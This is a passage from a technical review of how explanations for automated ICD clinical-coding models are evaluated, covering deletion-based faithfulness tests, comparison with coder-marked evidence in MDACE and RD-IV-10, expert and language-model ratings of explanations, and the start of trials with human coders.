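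LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor, so Edin and colleagues tried them on only one trained model and did not report faithfulness scores for them. On that model, the match with the marked evidence was 36.1% for LIME and 21.5% for KernelSHAP, compared with 39.9% for AttInGrad. LIME highlighted some text for almost every code, but both methods are too slow for a coder who has eight minutes per record.

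### Where attention went wrong

The quality of attention's highlights varied a lot by chance from one training run to the next. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation of the highlights' match with the marked evidence was 5.3 percentage points for attention and 1.2 for input times gradient. A hospital that retrained its model on the same data could get noticeably better or worse highlights from attention, even if the model's accuracy didn't change.

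Much of the variation came from tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. In runs where attention ranked more of these tokens in its top five, it matched the marked evidence less well and had lower comprehensiveness.

Edin and colleagues suspect that the language model stores information about the surrounding text at these positions and that the attention layer then collects it. Training doesn't fix where the information goes, so it can end up in different places each time. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding of a concept related to wound healing at the word "and".

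Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's match from 36.5% to 40.2%. AttInGrad still did better after the same correction, at 42.4%, so it must do more than filter out punctuation.

### Changing the training

Edin and colleagues also compared standard training with four alternatives. One trained the model to attend to the evidence coders had marked. The other three, which need no marked evidence, penalised large gradients, added disruptive noise or masked unimportant tokens. None of the four had much effect on the accuracy of the predicted codes.

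| Training | Attention: match (%) | Input times gradient: match (%) | AttInGrad: match (%) | Attention: sufficiency | AttInGrad: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| On marked evidence | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gradient penalty | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Noise | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

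Training on marked evidence made attention-based explanations match a coder's highlighting much more closely, but barely changed how well gradient-based explanations matched it. If the model had learned to rely on better evidence, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore think that this training mainly corrects the attention weights and does little to change the model's underlying logic. The worse sufficiency scores also support this interpretation, although they varied widely between runs.

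The gradient penalty and token masking improved the match for gradients by about 1.5 points and left it almost unchanged for AttInGrad. The paper's main result is that token masking with AttInGrad rivals training on marked evidence (41.9% against 42.2% for attention), but this is due much more to AttInGrad than to the masking. On a larger set of 242 summaries, the methods that need no marked evidence gave similar results.

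Comparing sufficiency between differently trained models is risky, because one model's confidence may drop more easily than another's regardless of which text is removed. Edin and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for comparing models on such scores, citing another paper from their group, *Normalized AOPC* (2024). Yet they also report that the model trained on marked evidence had a sufficiency score twice as high as that of their own approach. Random highlights scored about the same on all five models, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Comparing explanation methods on the same model is safer.

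In 2025, Beckh and colleagues also found that the gradient penalty performed nearly as well as training on marked evidence. They still recommend training on marked evidence when highlights must match a coder's exactly, because it produced more exact matches and fewer empty explanations. Developers also can't avoid marked evidence entirely, since Edin and colleagues used it to set the cut-off for their highlights.

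### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Like LIME, deletion tests run the model on altered notes that are unlike its training data. When the probability falls, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may be handling unusual text badly. This problem affects sufficiency tests more than comprehensiveness tests. In Edin and colleagues' tests, masking up to 100 random tokens lowered the probability by only 3%, so small gaps have little effect on the model. A sufficiency test keeps at most 100 tokens of a summary that may have had well over 1,000, which leaves text unlike any note a doctor would write.

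A method called ROAR retrains the model on notes with the same share of words removed, so that the altered text is familiar. But the researcher is then testing a different model from the one whose predictions need explaining. Token masking creates a related problem, because a model trained on masked notes may do better on a sufficiency test for that reason alone. That training probably doesn't fully explain the better scores here, since the gradient penalty improved (lowered) sufficiency just as much without any masked notes.

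Repetition causes a different error, a low score for text the model may well have used. Suppose a note mentions hypertension in the history and again in the discharge diagnoses, and the model gives the code a probability of 0.90. The software highlights only the second mention. Removing it lowers the probability to 0.88 because the first remains, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. Removing both might lower the probability to 0.20, for a comprehensiveness of 0.70. Related words can have the same effect as repetition. If the software removes "diabetes", the model may still infer the diagnosis from "metformin".

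Removing all the mentions together helps, and so does removing up to 100 tokens, as Edin and colleagues did. But an average over 100 tokens measures the quality of a long ranking, and a coder sees only the few words above the cut-off.

Developers can avoid the test by building a model in two parts, one that selects an extract and another that predicts the code from the extract alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such explanations as inherently faithful, because the second part can't use anything outside the extract. The reviewer still doesn't learn why the first part chose that extract.

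### What faithfulness could offer a reviewer

A faithful explanation can show that a model relied on something irrelevant, such as the heading of the diabetes clinic's template. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may persuade coders to accept wrong suggestions. They argue that when a model is wrong or relies on irrelevant words, its explanation can look plausible only if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction. Their argument holds for the template, but not for the earlier example in which the model overlooked "no evidence of" and a faithful highlight of "pneumonia" looked plausible.

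Both formulas compare the model with itself and ignore whether the code is right, so a wrong suggestion can score as well as a right one. Edin and colleagues reported separate plausibility results for codes the model found and codes it missed. Attention left 9% of the found codes and 47% of the missed ones without a highlight, compared with 0.2% and 9% for AttInGrad. These results are useful to a developer who also wants to show low-scoring codes. Edin and colleagues gave no such figures for wrong suggestions, which Beckh and colleagues say are hard to evaluate because there is no marked evidence to compare them with.

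The less helpful highlight can even score better on these tests. In the invented discharge note from the previous section, the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.56 although the CT scan had excluded it. Suppose the software highlights only the word "pneumonia", and the probability is 0.80 on this word alone and 0.06 without it. If the software also highlights "excluded", suppose the probability is 0.50 on the two words alone and still 0.06 without them.

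| Highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| "excluded" and "pneumonia" | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The first highlight scores better because it leaves out the word that counted against the code, but a coder would need that word to reject the code.

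## Comparison with evidence marked by professionals

Researchers measure plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words are good evidence for a code, by asking people with coding or medical training to mark the text that supports each code, then counting how much of it the software also highlights. A deletion test can't show this because it compares a model with itself. Two public collections of marked records exist, and their annotators followed different instructions, which affects every score based on them.

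### MDACE

In *MDACE* (2023), by Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, four professional coders worked through 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Two of them coded all the admissions for the hospital's bill and marked sufficient evidence, which meant they could move on once they had enough text to justify a code, as coders normally do. The other two coded 52 of the same admissions for doctors' fees and tried to mark complete evidence, meaning every passage that supported a code. The first pair marked about 13 spans per admission and the second about 107, partly because the second pair also assigned nearly three times as many codes. The average span was about two words long for both pairs.

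Before they began, the members of each pair separately marked the same three admissions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence. After they reviewed and discussed each other's work, alpha was above 0.95 for both. Some of the early disagreements were harmless because two coders had marked different mentions of the same diagnosis. Software's highlights are scored without such a discussion, so a strict scoring rule counts an error if the software highlights a different mention from the one the coders marked.

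Beckh and colleagues expected the sufficient evidence to be part of the complete evidence, but on a strict comparison they found this for only 55 of the 331 codes that both pairs had assigned in the same notes. They also found marks that make little sense alone, such as "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge similar flaws, such as a coder marking "effusions" where the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions".

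### RD-IV-10

Li and colleagues built a newer collection, RD-IV-10, from 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with ICD-10 codes. It has 5,391 annotations, or 36 per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE by their count. The average annotation is also longer, at 5.4 tokens, because the annotations include drugs, phrases and whole sentences as well as the names of conditions. One annotator, who has a bachelor's degree in medicine, marked all the summaries. A second, with a master's degree, checked some of the codes in 13 of them.

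The MDACE coders chose the codes themselves, whereas these annotators received the hospital's codes and looked for text to support them. An advantage of using the hospital's codes is that the models learned to predict them. When Li and colleagues checked PLM-ICD's eight highest-scoring codes, 78% matched the hospital's original codes, but only 55% matched the MDACE codes for the same admissions.

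An annotator who already has the code may accept weak support for it. The marked evidence for Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, includes "aspirin" and "Plavix". Both drugs act on platelets, and ICD-10 has a separate code, Z79.02, for antiplatelet drugs such as Plavix. Software that copied these marks could present "Plavix" as evidence for the wrong code and get a higher score for it.

The two annotators often disagreed about what to mark. One annotator's marks had an F1 of 53 for tokens and 32 for whole spans when measured against the other's. Scores for software are therefore better compared with figures like these than with 100. Whole-span matching is harsh, though, and in one case it counted "MRSA UTI" as a mismatch, apparently because one annotator's version ended with a space.

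### Four ways to count a match

Both groups of researchers use the same four scores. Each score compares either whole spans or single tokens, and requires either the same position in the note or only the same text. Cheng and colleagues introduced the versions that ignore position so that software would not lose points for finding a different mention from the one the coder marked.

In the invented discharge note, suppose a coder marks "urinary tract infection" in the hospital course. The software highlights only "tract infection" there, but also highlights the full term among the discharge diagnoses. Precision is the share of highlighted text that matches the coder's marks, and recall is the share of marked text that the software highlights. If capital letters don't matter and the position-independent scores count repeated text once, the results are:

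| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans, same position | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Spans, any position | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 67 |
| Tokens, same position | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 50 |
| Tokens, any position | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100 |

A single highlight can score anything from 0 to 100 depending on how matches are counted, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same count. Ignoring where words appear is fairer to the software here, but it can give credit for false matches. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which matches whether it stands for "hour" or "heart rate". The score also doesn't measure whether the highlight leads a coder to the sentence they need to decide on the code.

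### Quotations from Gemini against attention

Li and colleagues compared quotations from language models, medical terms linked to codes, and the attention weights of three coding models. The main comparison covers 64 of the 150 summaries. The language models received the summary and the description of each code, and had to list the passages related to that code. For the coding models, the researchers took the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights.

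| Source of the evidence | Spans, any position (F1) | Tokens, same position (F1) | Tokens, any position (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 24.1 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.6 | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| Linked medical terms | 9.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 0.7 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| LAAT attention | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| CAML attention | 0.2 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

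Llama 3.3, which a hospital can run on its own computers, did nearly as well as Gemini 2 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro found more of the marked words but highlighted about twice as many words in total. The linked terms are probably better than their scores indicate, because their labels came from another terminology and converting them to ICD-10 sometimes produced a different code for the same fall or disease.

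Even the best model's highlights were mostly words that the annotators had not marked. Some were reasonable. For a code for inflammation of the scrotum, Gemini quoted "right scrotal fluctuance", which the annotators had overlooked, but it also quoted "Perineal abscess", which is in a different part of the body.

Gemini was justifying codes it had been given, so even a close match between its evidence and the annotators' marks doesn't show why PLM-ICD or any other model would suggest a code.

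### How much the 200-token selection matters

The choice of 200 tokens lowers the attention scores a great deal. On average, the annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, so a highlight of 200 is about 15 times too long. By the paper's own counts, a perfect selection of that size, containing every marked word, would have an F1 of only about 16. PLM-ICD's 8.8 is therefore a little over half of the best possible score. (An appendix lists the 8.8 under the top 10% of tokens and implies about 8.5 for exactly 200, which makes no practical difference.)

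PLM-ICD's attention found 56% of the marked words, almost as many as Gemini 2 Flash (62%), but its precision was much lower, at 5% against 27%. When Li and colleagues counted only matches in the same position, the top 10% of tokens contained 32% of the marked ones, about three times what chance would give. Their description of PLM-ICD's highlights as randomly distributed is therefore too harsh.

Shorter highlights score better. In a separate test with only the 50 most frequent codes, PLM-ICD's position-independent token score was 6.0 when it highlighted 200 tokens and 12.0 when it highlighted 50. Gemini 2 Flash scored 31.4 in the same test. Most displays would highlight fewer than 50 tokens for one code, and by rough arithmetic a perfect selection of 50 would score about 29.

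Developers normally choose a cut-off that suits the marked evidence, and attention then scores much higher. Cheng and colleagues did this on MDACE, where attention scored 47.7 in EffectiveCAN, a convolutional coding model, and 28.5 in CAML, although one of their three CAML models did far better than the other two. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CAML scored 6.5. The cut-off can't account for the whole difference, because the marks in MDACE are shorter and more often just name the condition. But the gap between 37.3 and 8.8 clearly exaggerates Gemini's advantage over a sensibly designed attention display. A fair comparison would use some of the RD-IV-10 summaries to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it.

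### Training a model to mark like a person

A few human examples improved Gemini's quotations considerably. For each of the five most frequent codes, Li and colleagues added the marks from five summaries to the prompt and tested Gemini 2 Flash on the others:

| Code | Tokens, any position: without examples (F1) | With examples (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| I10, hypertension | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| E78.5, raised blood lipids | 59.7 | 78.2 |
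| Z79.01, use of anticoagulants | 43.3 | 54.8 |
| I48.91, atrial fibrillation | 34.8 | 56.2 |
| E11.9, type 2 diabetes | 37.4 | 44.8 |

The test covered between 11 and 55 summaries per code, so the figures for the rarer codes are rough. For hypertension, the improvement came entirely from Gemini highlighting fewer words. It found 80 of the marked words without examples and 78 with them, but the total it highlighted fell from 411 to 152. The examples for this code were all names of the condition, such as "HTN", so Gemini probably learned to leave out everything else.

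The result for Z79.01 is less reassuring because the examples included the doubtful marks on "aspirin" and "Plavix". A higher score may result partly from Gemini learning to accept the wrong kind of drug.

Training PLM-ICD's attention on Gemini's quotations raised its match with human marks by only about one point and barely changed its coding accuracy. Li and colleagues got a much larger change from an entity-recognition model trained on such quotations. The model labels stretches of text with codes, so it produces the evidence and the code in the same step. After training on 5,000 summaries, it matched the annotators' spans better than Gemini did (position-independent F1 of 30.6 against 23.0), but Gemini was better on single tokens.

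The cost was in the codes. With the 50 most frequent codes, the entity-recognition model's macro-F1 was 53.5, compared with 61.1 for PLM-ICD trained on the same small set. Its micro-F1 was almost the same, but the errors were different:

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Match with marked spans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 67.6 | 68.8 | 4.3 |
| Entity recognition | 60.9 | 76.3 | 30.6 |

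About 39 of every 100 suggestions from the entity-recognition model would be wrong, compared with 32 from PLM-ICD. It would miss fewer codes, though, which a hospital might value. Because this model can only suggest a code by labelling some text, every wrong suggestion would come with a marked phrase. Whether reviewers would catch these errors depends on those phrases, but the spans score doesn't assess them because it covers only text that supports a correct code.

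### What happened when they deleted the attended text

Li and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper at the EACL conference in 2026, also ran deletion tests on the three coding models. They measured how many of the eight highest-scoring codes were correct, not how far the probability of each code fell. With all MIMIC-IV codes, the results were:

| Model | Full text (%) | Only the top 200 tokens (%) | Without the top 200 tokens (%) |
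|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |

PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its accuracy when given only the 200 tokens. (The article's text gives 25% for this set of codes, which doesn't match its table.) These tokens made up around an eighth of the notes but contained most of what the model needed, so they are fairly faithful, even though they matched the human marks poorly and so scored low on plausibility.

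PLM-ICD still got more than a third of its top eight codes right without them. Li and colleagues think its pretraining helps it use the remaining text, and repeated mentions of a diagnosis would have the same effect. The team did not test the effect of deleting Gemini's quotations, so the comparison shows that Gemini's evidence looks more like a person's, but not that it is more faithful.

### One correct word in four cases out of five

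Beckh and colleagues sorted highlights into categories because an F1 score doesn't measure how often a highlight would lead a coder to the right place. They tested AttInGrad on 61 MDACE discharge summaries, using two of the PLM-ICD models that Edin and colleagues had trained.

An exact match highlights the same tokens the coder marked. A proximate match highlights at least part of every marked passage and no text more than ten tokens away. A partial match highlights some of the marked text, but misses a marked passage or includes text further away. In the remaining cases, the software highlights entirely different text or nothing at all.

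The better model, trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one token that professionals had marked in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much less common. Two of the researchers read the highlights that didn't overlap with the marked text and judged that about half meant the same thing, for instance because they came from another mention of the disease. Counting these as correct would raise the 80% figure to nearly 90%.

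One correct token is a low standard. Beckh and colleagues chose it because they assume that coders often need only a pointer to the relevant part of the record. That is reasonable when the code is right, because if the software highlights "peptic" where the coder marked "peptic ulcer disease", the coder will read the rest of the phrase. The software also highlighted related conditions, such as "anxiety" for a depression code, and drugs, such as "acyclovir" for shingles. Those highlights could mislead someone if they were the only evidence for a code, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition.

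A close match with the coder's marks did not mean that the model was more confident in the code:

| Type of match | Average probability, trained on marked evidence | Average probability, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Proximate | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Partial | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| No overlap | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Partial matches had the highest average probabilities, but probabilities varied widely within each group. A high confidence score therefore doesn't guarantee a precise highlight. Most empty explanations were for codes with very low probabilities, which the software would not have suggested anyway.

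### Short evidence is not a proven warning sign

Beckh and colleagues found that, across all 50 of Edin and colleagues' trained models, a model was more likely to be wrong about a code when it highlighted only a few words. The length of the evidence marked by the human coder made little difference. It may therefore be useful for reviewers to be more suspicious of codes with little highlighted text.

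The data don't support that rule. The test included only codes that the coders had assigned, so "wrong" means that the model missed one of them. Short evidence was associated with missed codes, but reviewers check codes that the model did suggest, so they need to know how often suggestions with short evidence are wrong. That also depends on the model's incorrect suggestions, which the test left out.

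An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a set of records supports 200 codes, and the model highlights short evidence for half of them and long evidence for the other half. It finds 40 of the first 100 and 80 of the second. Two hospitals could both observe this and still have very different wrong suggestions:

| | Short evidence | Long evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codes the model found (of 100) | 40 | 80 |
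| Hospital A: wrong suggestions | 40 | 5 |
| Hospital A: suggestions that are right | 50% | 94% |
| Hospital B: wrong suggestions | 5 | 40 |
| Hospital B: suggestions that are right | 89% | 67% |

Beckh and colleagues' finding is compatible with both hospitals. In hospital A, short evidence is a very good sign that a suggestion is wrong, but in hospital B, a reviewer who checked suggestions with short evidence more carefully would examine the wrong suggestions less carefully than the right ones.

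### No marks for wrong suggestions

The evidence scores in all three studies also leave out a model's wrong suggestions. Cheng and colleagues scored evidence for every assigned code, whether or not the model had predicted it, and Li and colleagues gave Gemini codes from the hospital's list. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they left out.

A method that scores well on correct codes could even give poor evidence for wrong ones. It earns points for finding the name of a condition, a related drug or a sentence that supports the code. For the wrong pneumonia code in the invented note, it would find similar text and highlight "Started antibiotics for suspected pneumonia". Li and colleagues make this more likely by prompting Gemini for passages related to the code without giving it the option to answer that there are none.

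The annotators of RD-IV-10 found no supporting text for about 199 of the 2,422 hospital codes, by the paper's totals. Li and colleagues attribute most of these to coding errors and list them as information about the quality of MIMIC-IV. As a first test, a researcher could check what each explanation method highlights for these codes. Ideally it would highlight nothing, or Gemini's output would state that no support was found.

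These codes are probably easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, which often arise from text that looks like support. A better test would collect a model's wrong suggestions and ask coders to mark the text that justifies rejecting each one, or record that the note contains none. Researchers could then count how often the display includes the marked text. For pneumonia in the invented note, the display would have to include "Chest CT excluded pneumonia". Douglas and colleagues also reviewed 200 wrong suggestions, but they compared the highlights with the code's description instead of with the reasons for rejecting the code.

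## Expert ratings of explanations

A rater sees a code with a snippet or a written reason and judges whether that text explains the code. Ratings don't require annotated records, and raters can give credit to good text that annotators did not mark. Annotators mark evidence only for codes that belong to the record, but raters can judge an explanation for any code, including one the model suggested wrongly. Few researchers have reported separate results for wrong suggestions.

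### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues had a physician rate CAML's explanations in 2018. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from the MIMIC-III test set and used four methods to choose snippets, one per method for each code. Each snippet contained the four consecutive words that the method scored highest, plus five words on either side. The physician saw the code, its description and the four snippets, but not which method chose each one. He selected every snippet that he thought adequately explained the code, and could mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

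| Method | How it chose the four words | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Highest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | Closest match to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Largest total word weights for the code | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | Strongest filter responses, weighted for the code | 36 | 13 |

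The first count apparently includes the second, because Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who later obtained the ratings, reported that 45% of the snippets were informative to either degree. The physician therefore found more than half of CAML's snippets inadequate. The gap of two between CAML and the code descriptions could easily be due to chance, and agreement between raters couldn't be measured because there was only one.

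The code-description method doesn't use the prediction model. It searches the note for words like those in the code's official description, so it can't show why CAML suggested a code. The physician still found its snippets informative slightly more often than CAML's, so he evidently favored text that resembled the code's description. Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no words matched, about 12% of all pairs of notes and codes, and admit that this gave the method an unfair advantage.

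Such text can support a wrong code. In the invented discharge note, a method explaining the wrong pneumonia code might select "antibiotics for suspected pneumonia". With five words on either side, the snippet would be "fever for two days started antibiotics for suspected pneumonia hospital course chest CT excluded". It ends one word before the rater would learn what the scan excluded, so a physician could reasonably call it informative.

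Mullenbach and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 codes were correct. Some were probably wrong, since only about 71% of CAML's eight most confident codes per summary matched the hospital's. The physician saw only the snippets, so he couldn't check whether a code was correct. A low rating could mean either that the method had chosen poor text for a correct code or that the record contained no good text because the code was wrong.

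### Professional coders and lay annotators

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) collected far more ratings in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*. They explained RAC, a transformer coding model, with its attention weights and with a distilled student, a simpler model trained to imitate it. They took 3,813 codes from the MIMIC-III test set that both models had predicted. Raters saw each code with its description and two snippets in random order, again without the method names, and rated each snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant.

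Two of the raters had no coding experience, and six were certified professional coders.

| Raters | Explanation | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Informative to either degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | Attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.3 |
| Professional coders | Distilled student | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.4 |
| Lay annotators | Attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.8 |
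| Lay annotators | Distilled student | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.3 |

The coders clearly preferred attention, but still called more than a third of its snippets irrelevant. The lay annotators gave higher ratings, especially to the student's snippets.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement between the coders and the lay annotators by dividing the number of snippets that both groups called highly informative by the number that either did. Agreement was 39% for attention and 7% for the student. These figures imply that the coders confirmed about half of the lay annotators' top ratings for attention, but only about 8% for the student. Researchers who hire raters without medical coding experience could therefore choose the wrong explanation method.

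The study can't show whether two coders would have agreed on a rating, because the counts add up to one rating per snippet in each group. Kim and colleagues relied on managers to keep the ratings consistent.

The scale was also lenient, because "informative" included text that was only related to the code's description. In a sample question about tooth decay, both snippets mention dental extractions, but only because those words were within five words of the chosen text. One method had chosen "and right heart catheterization", and the other had chosen four words about an abdominal operation. A rater could have approved either snippet because of the surrounding words, whereas highlighting only the chosen words would have made the mismatch obvious.

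Kim and colleagues did not compare the 3,813 codes with the hospital's codes. Keeping only codes that both versions predicted probably removed many mistakes, but not all, because the student model learns to copy the original model's errors. The dataset includes the hospital's codes, so they could have reported the ratings for right and wrong suggestions separately.

### Rating a snippet and checking a code

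A rater judges whether the text fits a given code. A reviewer has to decide whether the code is right, and text that fits helps with that decision only if it appears less often with wrong codes. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and raters judge snippets from two methods:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right codes with an informative snippet (of 80) | 60 | 52 |
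| Wrong codes with an informative snippet (of 20) | 15 | 2 |
| All informative snippets (of 100) | 75 | 54 |
| Codes with an informative snippet that are right | 80% | 96% |
| Codes with an uninformative snippet that are wrong | 20% | 39% |

Method A finds convincing text for 75% of right codes and 75% of wrong ones, so a good snippet leaves the chance that a code is right at 80%, the same as before the reviewer looked. With method B, a good snippet raises that chance to 96%, and a poor one is a reason to look more closely. A study that reported only the total would still favour method A. The ratings for CAML and RAC give only the equivalent of the third row.

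### A classifier in place of the physician

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to know whether the physician would have rated their distilled student models' explanations as highly as CAML's. They obtained his ratings from Mullenbach and colleagues, but the data didn't record which method produced each snippet. They rebuilt the four methods and matched them to the snippets as well as they could, for 99 of the 100 codes. In this reconstruction, CAML had 54 informative snippets instead of the published 46, and the convolutional network had 46 instead of 36.

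They then trained a classifier to predict whether the physician would have called a snippet informative. It turns the snippet and the code's description into vectors of 200 numbers each, s and d, and calculates

p = σ(a · s + b · d + k)

where a, b and k are learned values. The classifier was right for 67.2% of snippets when Wood-Doughty and colleagues held out one snippet at a time, and for 60.6% when they held out all the snippets for a code. Always answering "not informative" would have been right about 55% of the time.

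A more serious limitation than the formula's low accuracy is that the snippet and the code's description contribute to the score separately. Changing the code moves the scores of all snippets up or down together, so a snippet that scores higher than another for pneumonia also scores higher for a broken leg. The classifier can learn what informative snippets tend to look like, but it can't judge whether a snippet fits a particular code, as the physician did.

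Some of the published examples show the effect. For an aneurysm code, a snippet listing bowel and kidney operations scored 0.57, slightly more than one that described the aneurysm and its treatment (0.55). For a kidney stone code, a list of other conditions, from asthma to depression, scored 0.46, just above the cut-off of 0.45. For a heart failure code, the text "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo" scored only 0.39, although the physician had called it highly informative.

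The classifier also ranked the methods differently from the physician. In the stricter test on the snippets he had seen, it ranked the convolutional network first and the code-description method last. This is the reverse of the published order, though wrongly matched snippets may explain part of the difference.

Of 99 newly extracted snippets, the classifier rated 52 informative for the student of DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from code descriptions, and 48 for DR-CAML itself. The 95% intervals were 34 to 54 for the student and 34 to 53 for DR-CAML, and Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge that these make the methods practically indistinguishable. They still conclude that the student's explanations are at least comparably plausible. Kim and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt this. Its ratings came from professional coders rather than a classifier, and the coders found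 only 9% of snippets from a similar student informative, though that student imitated a different model.

### Does the student agree with its teacher?

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by comparing each student's output with its teacher's. For DR-CAML, the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was 0.79. An ordinary logistic regression, trained on the hospital's codes rather than the teacher's output, reached 0.04.

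The student was much worse at reproducing the teacher's decisions about which codes to suggest. With a threshold of 0.50, the student's micro-F1 against the teacher's suggestions was 0.416, so of the codes that either model suggested, both suggested only about 26%. For another teacher, a hierarchical attention network, the ordinary logistic regression matched the suggestions better than the student did (0.511 against 0.454). A different threshold might have improved the students' scores. At 0.50, a user who followed the researchers' advice to check first that student and teacher agreed would often have had no usable explanation.

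### Ratings of language-model evidence and reasons

Few researchers have published human ratings of the reasons that language models give for clinical codes. In *ICDAGENT*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe their system's explanations as accurate and trustworthy. They trained it with rationales for 15,000 MIMIC-IV notes, but *From Documents to Spans* points out that these rationales are hard to check by hand.

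*From Documents to Spans* had people judge short evidence spans instead. The spans came from the coding model's training library, which includes spans written by a language model. The raters judged 4,645 spans for 1,000 codes and found that 96.8% supported the assigned code, including details such as the side of the body. But a language model had already approved all of these spans, so a rater who accepted everything would have agreed with it 100% of the time. At an earlier stage, the language model had rejected about a third of the spans as implausible. Including some of those would have tested whether the raters noticed bad evidence. The paper doesn't describe the raters or report their agreement with one another.

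Other researchers use a language model as the rater. In *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged written reasons for codes forecast for a patient's next visit. It scored their medical soundness, their support in the patient's history and three other qualities. The test covered only correct forecasts, so it left out reasons for wrong forecasts, which are the most likely to mislead a clinician. GPT-5 also received the full list of correct codes, and some of the reasons it judged were ones it had written, though these were not labeled as its own.

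Physicians have rated explanations in neighbouring areas of medicine, sometimes with the same restriction to correct answers. In *MedGuideX* (2026), physicians compared diagnostic reasoning from two models, but only for 30 cases in which both models had reached the right diagnosis. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but leaves out cases in which a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis does harm.

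Even experienced raters may barely agree on which of two explanations is better. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for usefulness in deciding what to do and −0.06 for faithfulness, all close to chance. But their majority votes favoured the same method as a language-model judge on all three. Ratings like these can support a claim about which method people prefer on average, but they are weak evidence about any single explanation.

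Language-model judges are attractive because they can assess many more explanations than clinicians can. For *TRIAGE* (2026), which explains predictions of patients' risk, two clinicians read 120 rationales, and a language model then assessed 1,000 cases. The model's preferences agreed with the clinicians' where both were available, but the researchers say it can't replace clinical experts.

Asking separately about correctness makes ratings more informative. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients* did this for advice on bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The average ratings of the models' justifications were:

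| Model | Relevance | Clarity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5 | 2.32 | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Llama 4 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 2.17 |

Grok came first in every column, but among the other models clarity did not reliably indicate correctness. Gemini's justifications were clearer but less correct than those of GPT-5 and Llama 4. The same could happen with reasons for clinical codes, where a coder can see at once that a reason is clear but has to check the record to know whether it is correct.

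## Trials of coding assistants with human coders

Unlike ratings of explanations, a trial can record what coders do with a suggested code. Three research groups have measured coders' accuracy and speed with and without ICD coding software. Because of this comparison, their results mostly reflect the value of the suggestions.

### The Easy-ICD trial

Only one of the three trials was randomised, the Scandinavian one that Chomutare and colleagues published in 2025. Their tool, Easy-ICD, suggests codes for diseases of the digestive system. They invited more than 100 coders in Norway and Sweden, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 provided complete data. The participants were nurses, coding experts and physicians, and 11 had more than five years' experience. Each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries online in one sitting, first ten long ones (307 words on average) and then ten short ones (166 words).

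Nine participants coded the long notes without the tool and the short notes with it. The other six did the reverse. Five of the tool's suggestions came from a language model, and up to two more came from a program that compares the note's wording with the ICD's descriptions. According to an earlier version of the paper, coders could also reject the whole list. A senior Swedish coder had decided on the right codes beforehand and discussed difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague.

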